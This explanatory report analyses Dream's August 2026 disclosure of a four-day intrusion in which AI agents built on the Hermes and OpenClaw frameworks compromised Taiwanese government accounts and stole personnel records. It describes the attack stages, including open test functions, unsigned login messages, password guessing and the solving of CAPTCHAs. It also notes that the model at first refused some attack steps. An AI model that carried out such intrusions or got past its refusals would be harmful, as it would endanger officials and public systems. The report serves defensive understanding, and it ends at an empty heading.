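# Dream's August 2026 report on the AI-run cyberattack on Taiwan's government

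## Dream, Taiwan and AI agents before July 2026

In early July 2026 a team of AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools, spent four days breaking into Taiwanese government computer systems. The Israeli cybersecurity company Dream published an account of the intrusion on 12 August without naming the country. Dream reported 85 compromised government accounts and more than 2,500 stolen personnel records, according to Lagonsin's *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026). The Financial Times, which Dream had briefed first, identified the targets as Taiwanese. On 13 August Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

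### Models, agents and frameworks

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a piece of text plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models. By itself, the model only produces text. It can answer a question with a working command for searching a computer's files, but someone has to run the command and look at the result.

With an AI agent, nobody has to run the commands by hand. Software around the model runs each command and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to produce the next command. This loop continues until the task is complete or something stops it. An agent assigned to find out why a website is slow might read the server's records, try a repair, and try another if the output shows that the first one failed. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*,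 also distinguishes agents from conventional chatbots by their ability to execute commands, run software and carry out tasks for their users.

*Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article on the two products that matter most here, attributes the recent rise of AI agents to language models' growing ability to plan over several steps, review their own earlier output and use outside tools. Programmers took up the first popular agents in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Spies soon used agents too. By November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* had described intruders who ran much of an operation through Claude.

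The agent framework is the software around the model. It supplies tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, keeps notes so that work can carry over from one session to the next, and holds the standing instructions. Whoever runs the framework connects a model to it, often by paying a company for access over the internet, and can later swap that model for another. Antoniuk reported, for example, that Silent Lynx, a hacking group with suspected links to Kazakhstan, ran the framework Hermes mainly with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although Hermes comes from a different company.

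So the name of a framework doesn't identify which model was used or who might have been able to intervene. AI companies train their models to refuse many harmful requests, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account. The maker of a framework that people download and run on their own machines has much less control over its users.

A framework can also start several agents at once, called sub-agents, each with its own target or technique. A coordinating program collects their results. In an office, ten sub-agents might each read one supplier's catalogue and report the prices. The tool in the Taiwan case ran up to eight sub-agents in parallel, and Lagonsin reports that it worked in 12 rounds, or attack waves, over the four days.

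### Hermes and OpenClaw

Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a security company's review of several such incidents, says the operator built the tool from two existing frameworks, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Neither is a hacking product, and both are open source, so anyone can download, alter and run the code for free.

OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs around the clock, came first. The Austrian software developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under an earlier name, and it became very popular among programmers in the first weeks of 2026. The owner sends it a message on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it deals with email, looks something up or fills in a form. Steinberger has since joined OpenAI.

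OpenClaw's security was poor at first. ThreatCluster's *Hermes Agent Emerges Amid OpenClaw's Security Vulnerabilities* counts 138 vulnerabilities disclosed in 63 days and more than 42,000 copies of OpenClaw that anyone on the internet could reach; 63% of those copies lacked a proper login. These flaws put OpenClaw's users at risk, but they are unrelated to how the intruders got into Taiwan's systems, which had their own weaknesses.

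Nous Research, an American company known for freely available AI models, followed with Hermes Agent in February 2026. It was one of a wave of similar products prompted by OpenClaw's success and its security troubles. People use it for much the same tasks as OpenClaw. According to The New Claw Times, a news site devoted to these tools, OpenClaw is designed for breadth and connects to more than 50 messaging channels and other services, while Hermes is designed to improve with use. After a complicated task, Hermes writes a reusable file of instructions, called a "skill", and refines it on later runs. This could help an office worker produce a monthly report faster each time, and it could also help someone carry out a long intrusion.

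Both frameworks were very widely used by May 2026. The New Claw Times reported that Hermes was processing 224 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day and OpenClaw 186 billion. These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, so total use was presumably higher. Because so many people used them, knowing that an attacker chose these two frameworks hardly helps identify the attacker.

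### Single sign-on

Single sign-on, which also matters to this case, lets a user open many connected systems with one login. An employee logs in at a central service, which checks their password and perhaps a second proof, such as a code on a phone. When the employee then opens the payroll system or the document archive, the central service sends that system a digitally signed message confirming their identity. The system checks the signature and does not require a separate password.

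A common login is useful to governments because a ministry may run dozens of systems, built by different contractors in different decades, and staff would otherwise need a password for each. People with dozens of passwords reuse them or write them down. A central service also lets administrators revoke a departing official's access in one step and require a second proof of identity on all systems at once.

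But a fault in the shared login affects every system behind it. An intruder with one stolen account may reach everything its owner could, and a system that fails to check signatures properly will accept forged messages. Tenable writes that in the July case, a national single sign-on system connected a government portal to 21 other systems. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, says the agents mapped 21 government systems. Mapping a system means finding out that it exists and how it connects to the others, without necessarily gaining access to it.

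### Dream

Nearly everything the public knows about how the attack worked comes from Dream, also called Dream Security. Shalev Hulio, Sebastian Kurz and Gil Dolev founded the company in January 2023. It employs about 350 people in Tel Aviv, Vienna and Abu Dhabi.

Dream's founders are Hulio, its chief executive, Kurz, its president, and Dolev, its head of technology. Hulio co-founded NSO Group and ran it until some months before Dream began. NSO makes Pegasus, spyware for breaking into mobile phones, and sold it to governments. The Next Web's *Dream raises $260m at $3bn, tripling its value in 16 months* reports that this brought years of international controversy. Kurz was chancellor of Austria until 2021. Dolev had founded and run Wayout Group, which The Times of Israel's *Israeli cyber unicorn valued at $3 billion aims to help governments* (2026) describes as an intelligence-gathering company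 focused on internet-connected devices. Hulio and Dolev's experience in breaking into devices or gathering intelligence from them is relevant to reading an attacker's files.

Dream's customers are governments and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power, water, oil and gas. Globes' *Dream Security raises $260m at $3b valuation* explains that a typical security company sells a product for one problem, such as protecting databases, to any customer who needs it, while Dream tries to sell a full range of products to one kind of customer. It has three main products. Sphere is a national defence system that detects and investigates attacks by other states. Atlas lets a government run AI models on its own data in its own data centres. Hero is an autonomous "security researcher" that looks for vulnerabilities and works out attack paths, meaning sequences of steps that might lead from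 a first weakness to a chosen target. Hero is a defensive product, but by that description it does roughly the same work as the tool used against a government in July, so Dream has both the skill to recognise such a tool and a commercial interest in news about it.

Dream (2026) announced on 18 June, two weeks before the intrusion, that it had raised $260 million at a $3 billion valuation. It also said it had signed nearly $300 million in contracts since it began selling in late 2024, a figure that includes money customers have yet to pay. Globes cites estimates that yearly recurring revenue had recently passed $100 million. Hulio told The Times of Israel at the time that the founders had begun with the idea that the next cyber war would be "AI versus AI and not human versus human anymore".

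Dream had published findings about real attacks before, including one on the Gaza ceasefire talks. In August 2025 hackers used an email account of Oman's foreign ministry to send what looked like diplomatic letters to about 200 recipients, including Egyptian officials and mediators from the United States and Qatar. Opening the attached document installed software that could read the victim's correspondence and record conversations. According to Ynetnews' *Iran launched cyberattack on Gaza ceasefire talks, Israeli firm reports*, Dream traced the campaign to Homeland Justice, a group with links to Iran's intelligence ministry, and Dream's AI agents did much of the tracing.

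The other case involved Mustang Panda, a Chinese hacking group. According to Dream's summary, between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026 attackers sent diplomats, election officials and policy officials documents that were disguised as diplomatic briefings and matched the news at the time. Again, opening the file was enough for the attack to work. Both were phishing campaigns, which rely on a convincing message to get a person to make a mistake. The July operation instead exploited known kinds of weakness in web systems and passwords.

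### Taiwan as a target

China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwanese officials use the term "hybrid warfare" for a mixture of military drills near the island, disinformation and cyberattacks. In January 2026, Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, said that China had launched an average of 2.63 million cyberattacks a day on Taiwan's critical infrastructure during 2025. Most reports of the July case repeat this figure.

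A reader who pictures 2.63 million break-ins has the wrong idea. The bureau counts "intrusion attempts", and Focus Taiwan's *China launched 2.63 million daily cyberattacks against Taiwan in 2025* (2026) notes that it did not say how many succeeded. The total for the year was 960,620,609, a number that only automatic logging could produce. It covers nine sectors taken together, from government agencies, energy and hospitals to finance, water, food and science parks. The Taipei Times (2026) gives the bureau's breakdown by type:

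| Type of attack | What it involves | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Using flaws in hardware or software to get past login checks | 57% |
| Denial of service | Flooding a system with requests so that it slows or stops | 21% |
| Social engineering | Tricking people, mostly by email, into opening harmful files or links | 18% |
| Supply chain | Getting in through a supplier's network or software updates | 4% |

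The second row differs from the others because a flood of requests doesn't break into a system. The headline figure may well include single phishing emails and bursts of junk traffic alongside a prolonged attempt to break into a power company, and it doesn't separate them. The count also depends on the bureau's judgement that the attempts came from China.

The figure is more useful as a measure of pressure over time, at least if the counting method stayed the same. The daily average doubled from 1.23 million in 2023 to 2.46 million in 2024, then rose only about 6% in 2025. The 2025 increase varied widely by sector, with attempts on the energy sector rising roughly tenfold and those on emergency services and hospitals rising 54%. Politics seems to have played a part, with peaks around the first anniversary of President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in May and in November, when the vice president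 travelled to Europe. TechRepublic's *China Launched 2.6M Daily Cyberattacks on Taiwan in 2025* reports that attacks rose during 23 of the 40 military patrols China carried out near the island that year. That is a little over half, which is some evidence of a joint plan but hardly proof.

At the 2025 rate, four days would bring about 10.5 million attempts. Taiwan's defenders therefore had to find the July intrusion among millions of other attempts, and it would barely have changed the total.

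In May 2026 Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security, the agency under MODA that looks after government networks, gave a general warning that new AI models were making attacks cheaper and larger in scale. Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats* reports the agency's advice, which was mostly old-fashioned: fix known vulnerabilities, give each account as little access as possible, require a second proof of identity at login, and switch off unneeded test interfaces and outside services. Lagonsin lists developer interfaces open to the internet and a single sign-on link with no second proof of identity among the weaknesses behind the July breach.

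## The archive Dream found and the report it published on 12 August

Dream learned of the July intrusion from an archive of 1,395 files, totaling 160 megabytes, that the attackers' own tool had produced. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reported on 12 August that the archive had surfaced online during Dream's broader tracking of attackers, which TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* calls routine monitoring. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) instead says Dream was already investigating the campaign when it found the files. The first account is more likely, because CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, which quotes Dream's post at length, also says the archive led Dream to the operation.

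CyberScoop and TechRadar do not report where the archive was or why the attackers left it accessible to outsiders. Carelessness is plausible, since another hacker made that mistake. Tenable recounts a case that Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, published on 30 July. A Chinese-speaking operator had misconfigured Hermes and accidentally exposed a whole workspace, including target lists, attack scripts and session logs. Tenable knows of no connection between that person and the Taiwan operator.

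### What the files were

AsiaOne quotes Dream as calling its find the agents' "complete operational workspace". A workspace is the set of folders where an agent framework keeps instructions, notes and results. Agents that work for days must keep extensive notes because the model retains nothing between sessions. Sub-agents working in parallel also need each other's results in writing. A human team might share the same information by talking, which would leave much less for an outsider to find.

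Lagonsin reports that the files showed which targets, techniques and possible routes the tool had assigned to which agents. SecureWorld mentions internal status reports and logs, along with findings that the tool later threw out as false. TechRadar adds that the archive also held data collected from the targets. Each kind of record is good evidence for some things and poor evidence for others:

| Kind of record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
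|---|---|---|
| Assignments to sub-agents | How the tool divided up the work | Whether a person had a say in the division |
| Status reports and logs | What the tool tried, and in what order | Whether its account of the result is right |
| Scores and rechecks | Which routes it preferred and which findings it dropped | Whether it dropped anything real |
| Data from the targets | That someone reached the systems holding the data | What else the intruders took |

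The figure of 1,395 is therefore the number of the operation's records, not the number of files the intruders stole. The records do include some stolen material.

As many as eight sub-agents ran at one time during the attack. TechRadar mistakenly describes them as "eight open-source AI models". According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, Dream saw sub-agents labelled from A to Q, which makes 17 if the series has no gaps. All of them could have run on a single model, just as one chatbot model can serve many users at once.

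### The attackers' side of the story

Investigators of a break-in usually start from the victim's logs, in which a server automatically records logins and requests. Those logs show what happened on the server, regardless of what the attacker believed. Dream instead worked from an archive containing the attack tool's own record of what it did, which could be wrong. In an example SecureWorld gives, the tool's agents suspected a database flaw but later found that an email server had simply been slow to answer. They corrected that error themselves, and Dream counted seven such false positives. But the agents doing the checking belonged to the same tool as the agents they checked, so they could have missed a mistake common to all of them.

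The stolen data is harder to doubt than the count of compromised accounts, which depends more on the tool's own records. A program can wrongly record that a password worked, but it is much less likely to generate thousands of fake personnel records that match real officials, and the government could check the records against its own. MODA, Taiwan's digital ministry, investigated from the victims' side, but its statement, as AsiaOne reports it, includes none of Dream's totals.

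The word "complete" is also hard to justify from the files alone. Dream could check whether the 12 attack waves followed each other without gaps, but it could not find work that never reached the folders. If the operator ran some commands by hand in another window, or discussed targets with a superior over the phone, the workspace might contain no sign of it. The archive is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of how little people did.

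### How Dream made it public

Dream's research group published "Inside a Multi-Agent AI Framework Used to Compromise Government Entities in Asia" on Wednesday 12 August, a little under six weeks after the operation ended. The post named no country, which *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) attributes to company policy. But Dream had briefed the Financial Times beforehand, and a person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the target was Taiwan. The newspaper published its story the same day, so leaving Taiwan's name out of the post had little practical effect.

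Dream also said that it had notified the affected government bodies through national computer emergency response channels, Lagonsin reports. Most countries have an emergency response team that takes in warnings about attacks and passes them to whoever runs the affected systems. Using it is normal practice and lets a company warn a government without publicity. Lagonsin gives no date for the notice. CNN's report in Egypt Independent credits Dream with having "first discovered the attack", but MODA says its own monitoring units detected the activity in July and that warnings to agencies began on 20 July. Dream was the first to tell the public about the attack, but without the date of its notice, it is unclear whether it was also the first to know.

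### What Dream kept back or did not know

Reuters asked Dream for the data, and the company declined to share it. SecureWorld reports that the intruders took internal database credentials as well as personnel records, so publishing the archive could expose the same officials again and help other intruders. That is a good reason not to post it openly, but a weaker reason not to show the files in confidence to another security company.

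The post also contains none of the usual technical indicators, including hashes, according to Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, in comments TechRadar published. Indicators are traces that other organisations can search for in their own systems, such as the network addresses an attacker used. A hash is a short code computed from a file that lets anyone recognise an exact copy of it. Hogue-Spears suggested that readers of any such disclosure ask "what can we hunt on tomorrow morning?"

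Some indicators would have been of little use, such as the hash of an unmodified copy of Hermes, which would match the copies of many innocent users. Hogue-Spears also says that the activity looks like a security scan in ordinary logs, and that the sequence of steps across several systems sets it apart. But network addresses or hashes of scripts that the attackers wrote themselves could have helped another government find out whether the same operator had accessed its systems. Dream gave more detail about the attackers' method, enough for SecureWorld to describe the attack stage by stage from the post, including the classes of weakness involved.

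Dream did not name the language model because its researchers could not determine which one the attackers used, Tom's Hardware reports. Without that information, Dream cannot fully support one of its main claims, that the attackers assembled everything from public parts. Hermes and OpenClaw are public. The model probably was too, since SecureWorld reports that it at first refused some attack steps, as models released to the public often do.

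Hogue-Spears also noticed an inconsistency. According to the post's summary, the attackers installed backdoors, which are hidden ways back into a system. But according to the detailed account, a login check blocked the web shell, a small program that would have let them run commands on the server. Both statements could be true if "backdoors" in the summary includes some other form of lasting access, and Lagonsin does report that Dream found persistent access to one government web application. Someone with the files could probably resolve this quickly.

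When Tenable reviewed the case, some time after 13 August, Dream was still the only organisation to have published an analysis of the archive. Experts from half a dozen other companies had commented on Dream's post by then, but their comments did not independently verify its evidence. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust qualified one remark to SecureWorld with "If the reporting is accurate".

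### The argument about cost

Dream concludes that the cost of attacking has collapsed without a similar fall in the cost of defending. Amir Becker, its chief business and strategy officer, spent years running cyber operations for Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, according to Paganini. In a statement quoted by Lagonsin, he said, "The limit on an operation like this used to be people". He added that an attack on national infrastructure once took a sophisticated team, a budget and months of work, while this one ran for four days on public components. Becker told the Financial Times that he had never seen such autonomy directed at a government, and that every government should now take attacks of this kind as its "basic assumption".

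Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, which arranges for outside researchers to test its clients' security, agrees about the economics. He told SecureWorld that the unit cost of a capable intrusion had "fallen off a cliff" while the cost of defence had not changed.

Becker's comparison is a little unfair, though, because the months of work in the old kind of operation include preparation, while the four days cover only the time the new tool was running. How long the tool took to build is unknown. Dream's post suggests that building it took skilled work. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the company writes that a system working at this level "takes more work than 'just' running a model", and lists careful adjustment to the task, coordination of the agents and tuning of how they make decisions. Repeating an attack has clearly become easier, because an operator who has built the tool once can presumably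 use it against a second government with much less work.

The claim about defence is weaker. The weaknesses in this case belonged to known classes, such as developer interfaces left open to the internet, and closing one costs far less than months of a skilled team's time. Diana Kelley, head of information security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that defenders can find and fix many of these exposures before an agent gets to them. Defenders can also use agents to do this. Dream sells its product Hero to find weaknesses "before attackers do", and if Hero works as advertised, part of the cost of defence has fallen as well. The defender still has the harder job, as was true before AI agents existed, because the defender must close every serious gap across dozens of old systems and the attacker needs only one.

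### Dream's commercial interest

Dream sells AI-based cyber defence to governments, so a government that accepts Becker's "basic assumption" has a reason to buy its product. The company had raised $260 million eight weeks before the post appeared, and an attack by AI agents on a ministry is very good publicity for it. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about Dream's choice of a newspaper with a worldwide business readership for the first briefing, its stress on autonomy, and its step from one case to a warning for all governments.

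Dream's commercial interest is not much of a reason to think that it made up the evidence. MODA's confirmation counts against that, and so do parts of the post that a pure sales document would have left out. Dream reported that the attackers used no previously unknown flaw against the live systems. It also reported that when the agents searched sample code for new flaws, none of their findings led to a confirmed break-in, as both Tenable and Hogue-Spears note. Dream did not blame a state, which would have made a bigger story. It is also not unusual in having something to sell. Tenable's review recommends several of Tenable's own products, and Black Duck, whose employee wrote the sharpest criticism of the post, is a security vendor too.

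Dream has published other security research. Its *Research & news* page lists a June 2026 warning about a critical flaw in Samba, free software that connects other computers to Windows networks. In May it published four flaws in ScadaBR, a program for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment, after reporting them to the American cybersecurity agency CISA. Anyone with a copy of Samba or ScadaBR can test these findings, so they are decent evidence of competence. Outsiders can't check the July archive in this way as long as only Dream has it. In April, Dream introduced an article about its own AI security agent by saying that security people "don't trust systems they can't audit" and shouldn't.

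## The stages of the attack and what was taken, 1 to 4 July

Tenable dates the intrusion to 1–4 July, so the 12 attack waves averaged three a day. Within a wave, one sub-agent might guess passwords while another looked for forgotten test pages.

SecureWorld sorts what Dream reported into six stages, from reconnaissance to expansion. The order is logical, since the tool couldn't use an account before cracking it, but the stages didn't necessarily happen one after another, because the sub-agents worked side by side. The article doesn't match stages to waves or give the time of the first successful login, so the intruders may have got in within an hour or only on the third day. All the counts below come from Dream's reading of the archive.

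### Mapping outward from one portal

The tool began with a single government web portal. The agents went through the code that the portal sends to each visitor's browser to run its pages, and found references to connected services and to the national single sign-on system. Sign-on systems also publish some of their settings so that other websites can connect to them. The agents used this information to work out how the national login was organised, including its six subdivisions, and to locate 21 connected government systems.

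None of this required a break-in. Tenable treats the amount of public information as a weakness and advises organisations to check what their login services publish. It is a mild weakness compared with the others in this case, because other systems need to find a shared login in order to use it, and a well-built one stays safe even when outsiders know its layout.

The figure of 21 is the number of systems mapped, not the number entered. It is easy to misread because it often appears next to the number of cracked accounts. The intruders later got into some internal systems, but SecureWorld, Lagonsin and Tenable give no number for those.

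The count also includes important and trivial systems alike, so a ministry's case files and its meeting-room bookings would each count as one. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that an AI agent can map 21 systems in four days but can't know which of them matter to the organisation.

### Reading the public documentation

The portal's code also contained a link to a public documentation site for the national single sign-on system. Such sites exist for the programmers who connect government websites to the shared login, many of whom work for outside contractors. The agents followed the link. According to Tenable, Dream described this as a fully autonomous decision. The agents then copied the documentation, downloaded two sample projects and ran an automated review of the sample code for flaws.

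This stage resembles what a patient human specialist would do, but it seems to have contributed little. The review found one possible weakness, of a kind that lets a malicious web page send requests in a visitor's name. The intruders didn't get in that way. Tenable reports that the breaches came from flaws in the running servers, which ordinary testing from outside could have found without access to the code.

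The guide may still have helped indirectly, since knowing how a login is supposed to work gives an intruder a better idea of which checks to test. But hiding the documentation would have been a poor defence, because it would have slowed down the contractors and left all the server flaws in place.

### First access

The agents found several ways in, most of which needed no password. Developers often build in test functions that let them try a system without logging in each time. They are supposed to remove these before the public can reach the system, but some remained in live systems. According to SecureWorld, these functions gave a valid logged-in session to anyone who sent a request.

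Another weakness was in a data service that used a shared login. The service accepted messages confirming a user's identity even when they lacked a valid signature, so an intruder could pose as someone who had logged in. Lagonsin also lists a user database that required no login.

Taiwan's digital ministry, MODA, gave a partly similar account. According to SecureWorld, the ministry found that the agents used backup and test systems to reach other systems. A test system is a separate copy of a service where staff try out changes, and it is often less protected than the real one. This differs from a test function inside a live system, so the two accounts may describe different weaknesses. Both involve leftovers from development that outsiders should not have been able to reach.

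The best-known way in was password guessing. The agents tried predictable passwords on staff accounts at an employee portal and guessed correctly for 85 accounts. The portal used a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, but the agents solved it automatically. Tenable notes that no human operator had to test the accounts one by one.

SecureWorld and Tenable don't report how many accounts the agents tried, so the figure of 85 doesn't show how common weak passwords were. Guessable passwords were widespread if the agents tried 100 accounts, but if they tried 20,000, the problem was limited to a small group who had perhaps never changed their original password. The two cases would call for different responses.

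The reports also don't give the rank of the account holders. The Reuters story in AsiaOne refers to "unidentified officials", and SecureWorld calls them employees. An administrator's account can often create new users or change other people's access, which an ordinary clerk's account normally can't. One administrator's account among the 85 could therefore have mattered more than all the others.

### From 85 accounts into other systems

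Once the agents had working accounts, they tried them on the internal systems that accepted the shared login. Of the 85 accounts, 84 gave access to at least some of these systems. The agents needed no second proof of identity.

The percentage measures only what happened after the agents had cracked an account, not the success rate of the password guessing or the share of government systems that the intruders entered. A shared login normally gives its owner access to connected systems, and with no second check, a stolen password should work just as well for an intruder. The 84 successes therefore reflect a single weakness. The one failure is harder to explain. The account may have been inactive, or its owner may have had no rights in the other systems.

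How much the intruders could see depended on each account owner's permissions. In a payroll system, for example, an account might give access to only its owner's payslip or to everyone's. The count of 84 does not distinguish between these cases.

Lagonsin and SecureWorld name much the same weaknesses. The table matches each with what it gave the intruders and the usual precaution against it.

| Class of weakness | What it gave the intruders | Usual precaution |
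|---|---|---|
| Test functions left in live systems | A logged-in session without a password | Remove them before launch |
| Missing signature check in a data service | A way to pose as a logged-in user | Check every signature |
| User database without a login | The data in it | Require a login |
| Guessable passwords | 85 staff accounts | Issue random passwords and limit guesses |
| Too much trust between systems | Internal systems, through 84 of those accounts | Ask for a second proof of identity |

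Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security had advised two of these precautions in May, switching off unneeded test interfaces and asking for a second proof of identity. A second proof would probably have made most of the cracked accounts useless, but it would not have protected the open database or the test functions, which an intruder could use without logging in.

### No previously unknown software flaw

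Dream reported no zero-day in the attack. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists when attackers first use it. Such flaws are hard to find and can be very expensive to buy. A tool that found and used them by itself against a government would be considerably more alarming than the one Dream described.

Tenable adds that no single entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws explains the campaign either. The catalogue covers products that many organisations use, such as a brand of email server. When a maker repairs a flaw in one of these, every customer can install the update. A test function that a contractor left in one ministry's website is a mistake in that website alone, so it has no catalogue entry or update, and someone has to look for it.

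An agency could have installed every update on the day it came out and still have had all five weaknesses in the table, so the attack can't be blamed only on Taiwan's agencies being slow to install updates. Tenable similarly concludes that a defence built only around the catalogue can't fully deal with this type of attack. Its review is not entirely consistent on this point, because it elsewhere includes "publicly known vulnerabilities" among the Taiwan operator's techniques, without naming any.

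"Known" here describes the kind of mistake. The owners of these systems presumably didn't know they had made it, or they would have corrected it. Diana Kelley of Noma Security made the same distinction more broadly when she told SecureWorld that even the zero-days AI has found in publicly documented cases belong to classes that defenders have known about for years.

### What the intruders took

The personnel records are the best-documented loss. Dream reported more than 2,500 of them in its post, according to CyberScoop, and Tenable gives a minimum of 2,564. The number of people affected could be somewhat lower, because a record is normally one database entry and an official may have several, for example after changing posts.

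The Reuters story in AsiaOne places the records at Taiwan's justice ministry, but that link depends on the Financial Times' identification of the targets. The theft is sensitive because the ministry oversees prosecutors, prisons and the Investigation Bureau, whose work includes counter-espionage. The Reuters story does not indicate whether the records covered people in any of these services or only the ministry's office staff.

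It is also unclear what each record contained. AsiaOne, CyberScoop and SecureWorld mention "personnel records" without listing their contents. Personnel files generally include a name, a post and contact details, and some also include identity numbers, home addresses, salaries or the names of relatives. Names and office telephone numbers would be modestly useful to a foreign intelligence service, which could collect many of them from public directories. Home addresses and family details would be far more useful, especially for approaching or threatening someone.

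The intruders took other data too, according to SecureWorld:

- a full copy of a user database
- details of the internal network
- logins for internal databases
- secret keys that individual systems use to identify themselves to the shared login

In the short run, the keys and database logins may have been more dangerous than the personnel records. They belong to machines, so resetting all 85 employees' passwords would not have cancelled them. An intruder who still had a working key might have been able to return through a system that everyone believed was safe again. Stolen keys become useless once administrators replace them, but the harm from the personnel records could last much longer because officials can't change their dates of birth or career histories.

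According to SecureWorld, the tool combined backdoor access, cracked accounts and data services that required no login, so the 2,564 records may not all have come from the 85 accounts. If most came from the services without a login, the intruders could have taken them without guessing any passwords. SecureWorld lists the user database separately and doesn't give its size, so the 2,564 records may be only a small part of what the intruders copied.

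### Lasting access to one application

Lagonsin reports persistent access to one government web application, not to all 21 mapped systems. Such access often survives a password change.

It is unclear how the backdoor worked, since a login check had blocked the attackers' web shell. SecureWorld's list of the routes used to steal data closely resembles its earlier list of ways in, but has "backdoor access" in place of the test functions. The backdoor may therefore have been a test function that the developers had left there. An intruder could return through it, without installing anything, until somebody removed it.

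This is a guess, and the summary of Dream's post describes backdoors that the attackers installed, which is evidence against it. The difference matters for the clean-up because a forgotten test function is easy to remove once found, but if intruders may have planted their own software, the owner has to search the whole server and would often do better to rebuild it.

### Scanning other organisations

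The tool then turned to new targets. Dream listed government technology suppliers, a nuclear safety agency, a government email system and "7+ energy sector companies". In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says the agents were "scanning them all in parallel" for faulty settings, exposed administration pages and usable vulnerabilities.

To scan a system is to send it requests and see which services answer and whether the answers show signs of a weakness. A breach requires a further step, in which the intruder uses a weakness to get in. Many scans find nothing. Some published accounts of the case have blurred this difference:

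| Account | Nuclear safety agency | Energy companies | Suppliers and email system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, as quoted by CyberScoop | Scanning | Scanning | Scanning |
| SecureWorld | Scanning | Scanning | Scanning |
| AsiaOne | Scanning | No mention | No mention |
| Lagonsin | "Moved into" | "Moved into" | "Reached" |
| Tenable | "Reach" | "Reach" | "Reach" |

"Reach" could mean either, but "moved into" suggests that the agents got inside. Lagonsin's article draws on Dream's press release, so the stronger wording may have come from Dream.

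The quoted passage from Dream's research post is better evidence than either paraphrase, and it fits the rest of the account. Dream gave exact numbers of accounts and records for the first targets, but none of these five articles reports a cracked account or stolen file from the organisations the agents turned to later. Dream had good reason to announce a break-in at a nuclear agency if its files showed one. The public evidence shows that the agents scanned these later organisations, but not that they entered them.

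The scans indicate where the operation was heading. A supplier may maintain systems for several agencies, so one break-in there could give access to all of them, and an email system holds correspondence from many offices. According to SecureWorld, the agents looked for the same kinds of exposure they had found at the first targets. This was sensible, since organisations that use the same contractors may have the same weaknesses. Kelley told SecureWorld that the activity had spread from government bodies to private companies, which may not have thought of themselves as targets in a campaign against a government.

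A nuclear safety agency inspects and licenses the use of nuclear material but does not operate reactors, so even a successful break-in would not by itself have given anyone control of a nuclear plant. Breaking into an energy company would not necessarily have given control of the power supply either, because the companies' office computers and public websites are normally separate from the equipment that controls it. Dream, as quoted, does not specify which of the companies' systems the agents scanned.

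Tenable and Dream also differ, less seriously, on the order of the targets. Tenable describes the attack moving from the government portal to the nuclear agency and then to the energy sector. Dream wrote that the agents scanned all the later targets in parallel. If so, the nuclear agency did not come before the energy companies, and the order of the list is not a reliable guide to what interested the attackers most.

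### After 4 July

What the attackers did with the data is unknown. AsiaOne, SecureWorld and Lagonsin report no ransom demand, sale or publication of the records, and no case of the tool deleting data or shutting down a service. This fits spying better than ordinary crime. Spies have good reason to use a list of officials quietly, for instance to choose whom to approach or to write more convincing fake emails, and the officials might never learn where the sender got their details.

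The stolen passwords and keys may also have remained usable for some time, and the operator could have returned until the agencies cancelled them. The first warnings to agencies came on 20 July, 16 days after Tenable's end date for the operation. MODA has said that the affected agencies have finished handling the incident, but its statement, as reported by AsiaOne, doesn't give the date when each agency cancelled the stolen logins.

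People other than the attackers may have some of the stolen data, because it was in the archive that Dream found online. Dream has not said how long the archive was accessible or whether anyone else downloaded a copy.

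## How the tool chose and changed its plans

According to Dream, the attack tool chose among techniques that were already public, put them in order, and changed the order as results came in. When it got stuck, it looked up more of them. The Tom's Hardware headline credits the tool with devising "effective hack strategies in real-time", which could suggest that it invented new ways to break into computers, but Dream's account doesn't describe that. CNN's report on the case, which ChinaTechNews.com reposted, lists planning the next attack paths among the tasks that Dream said the agents automated.

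"Real-time" also needs qualification, because the larger changes of plan seem to have come between attack waves, which averaged three a day. Individual sub-agents could switch sooner. Lagonsin reports that they changed tactics when blocked, without a person directing each step, but gives no timings. In JADEPUFFER, an unrelated extortion campaign that Tenable describes, an AI agent diagnosed a failed step and issued a corrected version within 31 seconds. That figure is weak evidence of how fast the Taiwan tool replanned, because repairing one step is a much smaller job than rearranging a campaign.

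Older attack programs can also react to failure, but a programmer has to write in advance what they should try next. Tenable calls this scripted branching. It judges the Taiwan tool to have been more flexible because the tool fetched techniques from public sources during the operation instead of depending on a set loaded beforehand. This is a fair argument, since nobody could have written a branch for a web page that the tool had not yet found. But people presumably designed the wider routine in advance, including running a wave, scoring the results, doing research and rechecking.

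Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck told TechRadar that the new element was chaining, in which one result becomes the starting point for the next attack. He did not consider the scale new, since automated scanners have tested thousands of web addresses at machine speed for twenty years. A scanner normally gives a person a list of possible weaknesses and the person decides what to do with it, but in July the tool made many of those decisions itself.

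### The division of labour

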